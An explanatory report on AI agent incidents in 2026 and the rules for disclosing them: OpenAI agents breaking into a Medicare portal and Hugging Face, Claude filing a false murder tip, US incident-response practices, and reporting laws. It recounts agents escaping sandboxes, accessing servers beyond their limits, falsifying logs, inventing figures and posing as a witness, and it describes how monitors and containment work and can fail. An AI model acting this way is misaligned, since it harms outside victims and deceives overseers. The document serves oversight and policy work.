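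Australian officials had some warning that their systems were at risk. On 27 May the Department of Home Affairs told 104 government agencies that the most advanced AI models were shortening the time available to fix flaws, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank (ASPI (2026)). Services Australia has a poor record of reporting its own breaches. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency took at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator after learning of them. OpenAI's 29 days look better by comparison, but Services Australia's record is a low standard.

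### The hearing of 6 October

Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney and sent Kwon, who opened with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. It was also extending its review of old tests back to November 2025.

As evidence that the new approach worked, Kwon said that the week before, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. He credited live monitoring of models in training. If the 48 hours ran from the hack itself, OpenAI had cut the delay from nearly twelve weeks to two days, mostly through faster detection. However, an agent can still do a lot in two days, and this is only one case.

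Kwon also supported mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was already planning to legislate. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that the company had searched its transcripts and found no comparable breach of an Australian government site.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident three days later. On 18 July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It posed as a possible witness and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The police flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude had been making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

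Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. Claude therefore broke no explicit rule, except arguably the one against destructive submissions, and it did not break into anything. An incident like this could easily fall outside a reporting scheme designed for intrusions, even though a false lead in a murder case could do real harm.

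Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. It said it had ended the automated process and added a check for future tests. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

### Where the time went

Published figures for these delays often measure different things. For example, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists 72 days for the Philadelphia tip, 84 days for the Medicare breach and roughly four months for Google's Gemini incidents. The 72 days are how long Anthropic took to detect its incident, the 84 days are how long OpenAI took to tell the victim, and the four months are how long Google took to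 confirm its incidents publicly.

The table separates these stages and adds the Hugging Face breach for comparison.

| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to notifying the affected party | From event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 97 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |
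| Gemini at three companies | Immediate, by Google's account | Before Google's public confirmation | About four months |

The second stage includes working out what happened and deciding whom to tell. OpenAI needed only a day for this after it noticed its agents' activity in July, partly because Hugging Face was already investigating the attack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had written up the incident by 12 August, and its email four weeks later was short. The company probably understood the basic facts early and spent most of the 29 days completing its account and deciding how to deliver it. The dates for Philadelphia don't show how Anthropic divided its nine days between these tasks.

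Google's delay has a different explanation. If its account is right, the company saw no need to tell the public, and neither detection nor private notice was the main problem.

Some incidents are harder to date. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents probed US government sites over the summer. The TechRadar piece lists State Department forms among the systems affected by agents. The delay could have been up to nearly four months, but these dates don't show how much of that time OpenAI spent detecting the activity, investigating it or giving notice.

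Outsiders also found some cases. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that OpenAI agents had tried to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico on 25 and 26 May and into Data USA, a site that presents federal statistics, on 28 May. Engadget reports that both attempts seem to have failed, although the agent flooded the university's server with requests. OpenAI said it had already contacted both organisations, but the public learned of the attempts about four months after they happened.

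### What disclosures leave out

Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of agent incidents that records how much each public account reveals. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger had 59 entries on 30 October, covering incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Each entry must be a publicly reported incident in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. This category is broader than control incidents because it could include cases where an attacker tricked the agent.

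Manifold then checks each account for particular facts, such as the root cause, the model and version, the system prompt and the reasoning settings. The root cause was fully disclosed in 24% of incidents, or about 14 of the 59, and the exact model and version in 12%, or about seven. Manifold also found that 92% of what it calls "core details" about the agents' setup were not fully disclosed. It appears to distinguish full from partial disclosure, so an account that names the model but not the version would presumably count as incomplete. Manifold's Bastien Eymery says most of the incomplete accounts contain some information.

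OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have done badly on this test because it did not name the model. The agency could repair the flaw without knowing which model was involved, but other organisations need the name to judge whether they use the same model, and researchers need it to compare incidents.

The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The true median is probably longer, because Manifold can only count incidents that someone has reported. Suppose ten incidents occur on 1 September, and developers disclose five after 30 days and five after six months. A ledger compiled on 30 October would include only the first five and give a median of 30 days, but the median for all ten would be more than three months.

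Manifold benefits commercially if customers conclude that developers reveal too little, which is a reason to check its scoring against the original accounts. Anyone can do this because the accounts are public.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting misbehaviour

OpenAI introduced its own reporting rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It had promised them after confirming its part in an incident in which agents filled a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. The article also notes that the incident did not fit neatly into the categories of an EU code, signed by OpenAI, that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm.

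The framework sorts cases into those ready for disclosure, those that need a minor investigation and those that need an extended one. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette* reports that each published account must state what happened, how OpenAI discovered it, what remains uncertain and what the company is doing about it. OpenAI may publish before it has a full explanation or a fix. If staff disagree, the case goes to the Safety Advisory Group and then, if necessary, to the company's leaders.

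This should speed up reports about behaviour that affects only OpenAI. But cases involving third parties get an extended investigation, so the incidents that outsiders most need to know about may take the longest to publish. The framework would work better if it set a separate, short deadline for telling the third party.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework, on behaviour from the previous six months. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission while researching a Californian county's budget, failed to get the figures, and invented them. None of the six was about the Medicare portal, so Australians did not learn of the breach from OpenAI's new reporting system. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier, but leaving the breach out was defensible because the agency had confirmed the flaw only the day before publication.

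### Why the incident counts differ

Other people who count agent incidents get very different totals.

| Count | Total | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security's ledger | 59 | July 2025 to September 2026 | Publicly reported harmful actions that the operator did not intend |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 | Since 2022 | Incidents involving autonomous agents, such as deleted files, intrusions, payments and interference with shutdown controls |
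| Accounts from four developers, counted in the TechRadar piece | About 30 | July to October 2026 | Unauthorised actions in training or evaluation |
| The same author's own tally | More than 80 | July to October 2026 | The same kind of action, from developers' reports and other documented cases |

The Vienna database, whose total ITWeb reports, has about half as many incidents as Manifold's ledger even though it covers a much longer period. The maintainers of the two probably set different thresholds for how serious an incident must be, group related events differently, and last updated their records at different times.

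How a database groups cases can considerably change its incident count. OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms, which could be recorded as 53 incidents or as one.

The totals also depend on what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists both the Medicare breach and a consultancy report that allegedly cited nonexistent works as AI incidents, but only the breach involved an agent breaking into a server. A rise in any of these totals may also reflect more searching, since OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their cases by reviewing old records. Calculating an incident rate would require the number of agent runs from which the incidents came.

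### Reasons to wait, and when they apply

Developers have two main reasons to delay disclosure. An early statement might be wrong if their investigation is unfinished, and attackers who hear about any flaw the agent used could exploit it before it is fixed. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the right timing depends on the type of incident and how long repairs take, but he considered 70 days far too long.

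Security researchers face the same problem when they discover a flaw in someone else's software. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they tell the owner privately, give the owner time to fix the flaw, and then publish the details. Keeping the flaw secret during the repair protects users from attackers.

While a flaw is unpatched, a developer therefore has reason to delay telling the public but to tell the owner quickly. From 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI knew about a serious weakness in a government server, while the agency that could repair it did not know about it. An attacker who found the weakness could have used it throughout those weeks.

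The unfinished investigation is also a weak reason to delay telling the owner. On 12 August OpenAI could have told Services Australia which page was affected and that more information would follow. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw about two days after they began checking it. If they had taken two weeks to handle the matter and go public, as they did in September, Australians would have heard about the breach in late August. The 14 days between OpenAI's email and Albanese's announcement look reasonable by comparison, because the agency used some of that time to strengthen its systems.

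OpenAI did follow one part of the practice. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says the company prefers to report flaws through security email addresses, national response teams or private reports on GitHub. Emailing a security inbox is sensible for a researcher reporting a bug, but it was a poor way to report an intrusion by OpenAI's own agent, because the victim then has to look for damage as well as fix the flaw, and may need to inform ministers, regulators or the police. Unlike most outside researchers, OpenAI also had an interest in keeping the breach quiet.

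Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that agent reports could borrow from CVEs, the standard public entries for known software flaws. A CVE entry identifies the affected product, usually with its version. Agent reports could identify the model in the same way, which Manifold's ledger does for only about one in eight incidents. Nelson acknowledged that agent reports and CVEs are not equivalent and that agent incidents will be hard to standardise.

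Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. The TechRadar piece says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, its record of the breach would have expired on 17 September, two days after it confirmed the flaw and five days before it first asked OpenAI for details.

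## The US government's incident guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, ten days after OpenAI apologised in Sydney, three US agencies published advice for developers whose agents exceed their limits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA titled it *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. An executive order requires agencies to use it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

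The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may also use them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face fit that description.

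### The workshop in May

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to include AI in the standards and procedures for responding to incidents. NIST held a workshop about this on 14 May 2026, two days after an OpenAI agent left the note that started the first message board. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST's agenda lists a panel on who should do what when agents cause incidents, with a panellist from Hugging Face, which agents broke into two months later.

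In their opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, and harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system. They counted prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, as an attack. NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

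Developers were wary of strict reporting rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. That concern is reasonable for formal reports to a regulator, but it is a poor guide to how quickly to warn a victim, as OpenAI's 29-day wait to contact Services Australia showed.

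### What counts as a control incident

gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, sets out the agencies' definitions. A control incident requires significant, uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to act.

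An event that only risked becoming one, foreseeably or imminently, is a near-miss.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, it was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

A control incident does not have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples, listed in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, include unauthorised payments, movements of physical machinery and messages to outsiders. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police could therefore count as one if the action was significant and breached at least an implicit limit.

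The October definition also does not require harm, unlike the working definition of misuse and malfunction that Raunak and Cihon presented in May. AISI's agents caused no known harm in July, but their unsanctioned actions fit the October definition. The word "implicit" matters here too, because AISI had not spelled out the limits that the agents breached.

### Three invented events

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program inside a sandbox. The agent may read a file of customer data to reproduce the fault, and it may open one public web page through a monitored gateway.

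| What happens | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves the sandbox unprompted and explores the developer's network | Control incident |
| The agent obeys a malicious instruction planted in the web page and sends the customer file to a stranger | Neither a control incident nor a near-miss |
| The agent decides by itself to send the file to an outside server, and the gateway stops it just before it does | Near-miss |

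The escape counts as a control incident even though the agent never left the developer's network, because a control incident does not have to affect anyone outside. If the agent then entered another company's server, the incident would be more severe but still in the same category.

The instruction planted on the web page does the most damage of the three, but it falls outside both definitions because an adversary directed the agent. The developer has suffered a cybersecurity incident in which its agent was the target. If the agent also switched off its own log, which was not part of the planted instruction, that step could be a control incident.

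The attempted transfer is a near-miss because the agent was allowed to read the file and the gateway blocked the transfer. If the agent had broken into a locked database to get the file, the break-in would be a control incident even though the gateway blocked the transfer.

The definition is harder to apply when one agent instructs another, as when an agent posted "GO" before the attack on Hugging Face. Since the definition covers "one or more" agents, it is sensible to treat the agents as a single group, and nobody outside that group had ordered the attack.

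### Prepare and detect

The agencies group the practices into five stages. Four of the practices apply before anything has gone wrong.

Under **Practice 1**, which covers technical controls, developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, run it on machines they discard after one use where possible, and let it contact only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to find misconfigurations and flaws often. OpenAI didn't design its July tests on that assumption, since containment depended on a shared service that the agents were able to exploit. The agencies also want developers to pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) or run a model without monitoring.

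**Practice 2** deals with people and includes drills, severity scores, outside auditors and a channel through which outsiders can report problems. Senior leaders should let work start or resume only if they find the risk acceptable, although one assessment can cover many runs. The quality of their decision depends on the information they have, as OpenAI's restart of 7 July showed.

Under **Practice 3**, developers should define what each agent may do and then monitor the model, its harness, the host machine and the network. They can also plant canaries, which are decoys that no permitted task involves. For example, if an agent uses a fake password stored outside its sandbox, staff know it has left the sandbox.

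**Practice 4** is to protect the monitors. Agents should have no access to the logs, and staff should try to defeat their own monitors before relying on them. Because a monitor is often itself a model, the agencies advise treating everything an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

### Respond and recover

**Practice 5** calls for preserving evidence after an incident, including the model's weights, its test environment and the actions that controls rejected. It also calls for people to verify the key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them. These checks would be useful for searches like Anthropic's, in which Claude did most of the reading of its own transcripts.

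**Practice 6** is to stop the activity. Developers should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agents accessed, and remove any backdoors or hidden channels. OpenAI's August system is slower because it leaves the decision to staff. The agencies also want a shutdown policy for cases where a monitor fails or something interferes with it.

**Practice 7** covers the restart. Developers should rebuild from verified copies, confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Rerunning the agent may not show this. Participants at the May workshop pointed out that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The agencies suggest replaying the record of the original incident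 instead, so that the controls are tested on the same actions.

For incidents during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning a repair that neither reinforces the misconduct nor makes it harder to detect later. If a developer simply penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it, the model might learn to avoid the monitor.

### Report

The reporting practices apply throughout an incident. Under Practice 8, developers notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them to reach its target. They also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff.

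Under **Practice 9**, developers should first meet their legal duties to report, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a report on the compromised system alone would omit this.

**Practice 10** is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. This wording gives developers a lot of discretion. For example, OpenAI could have argued that it was not feasible to tell Australians about the Medicare breach until it had finished investigating.

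### Objections to the scope

A developer can ignore all ten practices without penalty. A National Law Review article nevertheless predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Its author belongs to a task force in NIST's AI consortium, so she may be inclined to think the work is influential. Her prediction is still plausible, because a victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had no automatic shutdown when three government agencies had recommended one.

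The most detailed criticism comes from the TechRadar opinion piece. Its author says that about half of the incidents developers disclosed between July and October affected an outside organisation. None of these organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. The author's security company, Mitiga, stands to gain if potential victims spend more on protection.

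The criticism is partly right. Practice 8 should help victims, because it directs the developer to contact them and share evidence. But it doesn't explain how an organisation like Services Australia should prepare for such a message. TechRadar advises companies to make themselves easy for developers to find and to agree notification terms with their agent vendors. A contact point that staff watched around the clock would have helped Services Australia, but vendor terms would not have, because it was not OpenAI's customer in this case.

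TechRadar also objects to the exclusion of planted instructions. A company that uses an agent to read email has good reason to worry about them, and in the first hours of an incident it may not know whether the agent acted on its own. The immediate response is much the same either way: stopping the agent, revoking its credentials and keeping the logs.

The last objection, from TechRadar, is that the four layers named in Practice 3 do not include accounts, access tokens or the permissions that let one program act inside another. Suppose an agent uses a stolen token to read files in a cloud service that its network rules allow. The network log may record only a connection to an approved address, while the service's log records which account opened which file. The agent also can't easily alter the service's log, because another company keeps it.

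NIST had heard about this problem at the workshop in May, where Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advised organisations to catalogue their API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. In Practice 6, the agencies tell developers to revoke credentials, but TechRadar notes that this covers only those "under the organization's control". A developer whose agent takes another company's passwords can't cancel them, but it can tell that company which ones were taken.

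### Why the agencies drew the lines there

The narrow scope makes more sense alongside NIST's other plans. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned update of SP 800-61, NIST's main incident-response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, which include planted instructions under the categories from May. A possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. The road map lists voluntary principles for agents in training and testing as a separate document, and the October practices match that description.

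Separating incidents by cause is also useful in practice. After a prompt injection, investigators need to find the attacker and the page that carried the instruction, while after an uninstructed escape they need to examine the model's training, task and containment. Counting both in a single category could make it hard to tell whether models were becoming less obedient or attackers more active.

Companies that use agents already had the six-agency guide from May. CISA and its partners recommend giving agents identities and limiting what they can access, and the NSA lists excessive privileges among the risks the guide covers. This answers part of TechRadar's objection about credentials, but only for a company's own agents. The guide gives little help to an organisation whose systems have been entered by somebody else's test agent. The updated SP 800-61 might help, but NIST has set no deadline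 for it.

### A common record of near-misses

The agencies ask developers to share near-misses, but developers describe similar events in different ways. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short common record that organisations in different countries could exchange. For the blocked transfer in the invented example, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
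| Assignment and tools | Repair a program; could read one customer file and open one web page |
| Action beyond the assignment | Tried to send the file to an outside server |
| Evidence | Gateway log and the agent's recorded commands |
| Detection and containment | The gateway blocked the transfer and staff stopped the run |
| Effect on others | None found |
| Conditions for resuming | Staff removed the customer file and repeated the test |

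The record would separate what investigators observed from what they think the agent intended. An agent's own explanation would not be enough, because it may be wrong or invented. Organisations could keep exploit details confidential and publish a summary.

Eurasia Review acknowledges that independent tests, protected logs and careful reports cost money, and that smaller research teams might be unable to meet a standard designed for the largest developers. It suggests shared templates and testing facilities to lower the cost. The organisation with the least money may be the first to discover a problem, so a short form would be better than a thorough one that few people complete.

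There is no agreed definition of a near-miss. Eurasia Review treats AISI's July test as one because the agents caused no known harm, but under the October definition it was a control incident. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real found that it is also unclear what counts as a near-miss in ordinary cybersecurity. They proposed four categories, based on whether a person or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive.

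The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. Its monitor collects cases from the news, so it leaves out near-misses that stay inside a developer's test environment.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the summer's incidents, argues that every test run should leave a record that the evaluator can check later, even if there was no known problem. An evaluator that discovers a faulty setting three months after a run could then tell each customer whether the fault had affected their runs. The records would also give the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate of near-misses.

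### Early signs of use

Some companies have begun to use the guidance, at least for marketing. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* matches the practices to asset inventories and anomaly detection for industrial equipment. Nozomi sells such tools, so its post suggests that vendors see a market, but it is weaker evidence that anyone has changed how they test agents.

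It would be hard to tell whether developers had adopted the agencies' practices. OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced live monitoring and stronger isolation by the end of August, before the agencies published anything, and members of a NIST consortium group on agent monitoring and containment commented on the practices before publication. A contract that requires an evaluator to follow the practices, or an incident report that uses the agencies' definitions, would be clearer evidence of adoption.

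National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve the legal protections that can keep documents out of court. A company that follows this advice may hesitate to give a victim the transcripts it should share under Practice 8.

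## Legal duties to report agent incidents

Under the October practices, developers should meet their legal reporting duties before they report anything voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, said the attack on Hugging Face fell short of the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

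New York and the European Union have reporting rules of their own, and Australia's government promised some in November. But such rules are still unusual. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses.

### What California makes reportable

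California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

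The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

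A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably did the last two, but the known damage was far below the required scale.

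Wiener's office at the California State Senate gave a broader impression in a press release, listing major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as examples of what companies would have to report without mentioning that somebody must be hurt or the harm must be catastrophic. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed several definitions in response to opponents. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

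The law gives large and smaller frontier developers the same duty to report, but only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so. The penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### The other rules compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments have since brought the act's definitions close to California's, but New York gives developers much less time to report.

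The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident by its consequences. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. The Code adds specific deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

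| Rules | Who reports | Reportable incident | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | The four kinds listed above | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Close to California's definition | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
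| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that signed its safety chapter | The Act's serious incidents, and serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
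| Australia's proposal (no bill published with it) | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia | Not yet defined | The Australian government, and possibly the affected organisation | "Rapidly" |

All existing deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But no deadline would have covered the 54 days that OpenAI took to notice the breach. A developer that rarely searches its old records is also less likely to discover something it must report.

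The existing rules also require developers to report to a government office but do not require them to tell the victim. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a company whose servers an agent had entered could not get one through a records request. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries, but these will be anonymised.

### Australia's proposal

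Australia may add the missing duty to notify the victim. In its digest for the week to 2 October, ASPI cited an ABC News report that the government wanted developers to notify both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate. Ministers hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of the year.

The formal announcement on 10 November was less specific. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, says companies would have to notify the Australian government rapidly, but it does not list a duty to notify the affected organisation. The announcement did not include draft legislation, a start date or a test for which companies the rules would cover. The government reportedly wants companies to notify both it and the affected organisation, but the eventual bill may not require both.

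The same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. One was to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Under the plan, developers would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The government has not published the full review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

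### An intrusion that injures nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking ability. The agent leaves its test environment, enters a software company's server and copies a few internal files. Nobody is hurt, the company's services keep running, and the developer finds out the next morning.

SB 53 does not require the developer to report this incident. The agent stole no model weights, and its escape caused no death or bodily injury. The law counts intangible property, so the copied files could count toward the $1 billion threshold, but a few files would rarely be worth that much. A $2 billion fall in the victim's market value caused by news of the breach would not count, because the law excludes losses in the value of shares.

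The answer could change if the agent also falsified its logs to hide the intrusion from the developer. The fourth category requires no injury. Its exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and this test was designed to measure hacking. The developer would still have to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". METR and Redwood's investigators found that agents involved in the Hugging Face breach had falsified the recorded results of some actions, but the state's conclusion implies that this was not enough. Deceiving only the software company would not count, because the deception must be aimed at the developer.

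A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months by default. The escape might appear in a summary, but only if the developer considered it relevant.

New York would probably not require a report either, since its definition of a reportable incident resembles California's. Its 72-hour deadline is a fifth of California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

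The EU AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, so an escape by an unreleased model would probably fall outside it. The Hugging Face breach involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released widely two days before the agents broke in.

For a released model, whether the theft must be reported depends partly on what the files contain. If they contain personal data, the EU duties that protect fundamental rights could apply, since these include data protection. Theft of source code would count only if it amounted to serious harm to property. A company that has signed the Code should also consider whether the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, which it would have to report within five days. Developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether the theft of a few files meets that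 standard.

| Rules | Is a report required? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | "Death or bodily injury" |
| SB 53, if the agent also deceived its developer | Possibly | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act, unreleased model | Probably not | "Placed on the market" |
| EU AI Act, released model | Only if the consequences qualify | "Serious harm" or "fundamental rights" |
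| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the breach is serious enough | "Serious cybersecurity breach" |
| Australia's proposal | Probably, given why the government proposed it | None published yet |

California and the EU would both have required a report if the agent had encrypted a hospital's records and a patient had died as a result. Existing laws mainly cover disasters, and most incidents in 2026 were smaller.

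### Breach notification and computer misuse

Ordinary breach-notification law covers more kinds of intrusion, but it usually places the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which in the example is the software company. Under California's breach law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company's duty would also depend on whether the files contained personal information. According to OpenAI, the agents in the Medicare breach did not access any personal information.

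These laws also depend on the victim knowing about the breach. When Anthropic contacted two of the three companies Claude had entered, neither had noticed the breach. The developer may be the only party that can tell the victim that it must notify others, but breach law generally does not require the developer to do so.

Computer-misuse law applies to intruders. An analysis published by Mondaq suggests that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and state computer-trespass laws may be relevant to parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The federal act covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. In the example, the developer's staff only set a test, and the agent chose the software company as a target. The law does not treat an agent as a person prosecutors can charge.

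A prosecutor might argue that the staff knew an escape was likely and ran the test anyway, but this resembles recklessness more than intent. The case for intent would be stronger if staff learned that the agent was inside another company's server and let it continue. According to Mondaq's analysis, whether the agent understood that its target was real could affect how investigators judge whether the incident was foreseeable and whether the developer supervised the agent properly, but would not by itself satisfy a legal test of intent.

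A victim could sue for negligence without having to prove intent, or for breach of contract if the agent used a platform whose terms forbid such activity. According to the analysis, breach of contract is the most immediate legal claim in some cases. In AISI's July test, GitHub reportedly confirmed that an agent had violated its terms.

Computer-misuse law does not replace a reporting rule. It punishes intrusions or compensates victims, but does not generally require the person responsible to disclose an intrusion, and victims can't sue over a breach they don't know about.

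Australia is considering an offence that would not require prosecutors to prove that anyone intended an intrusion. The government's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said a company should never be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

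### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta reportedly claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. News reports do not mention a claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident under SB 53. Such a claim would be difficult to bring after the state had said the breach was not reportable.

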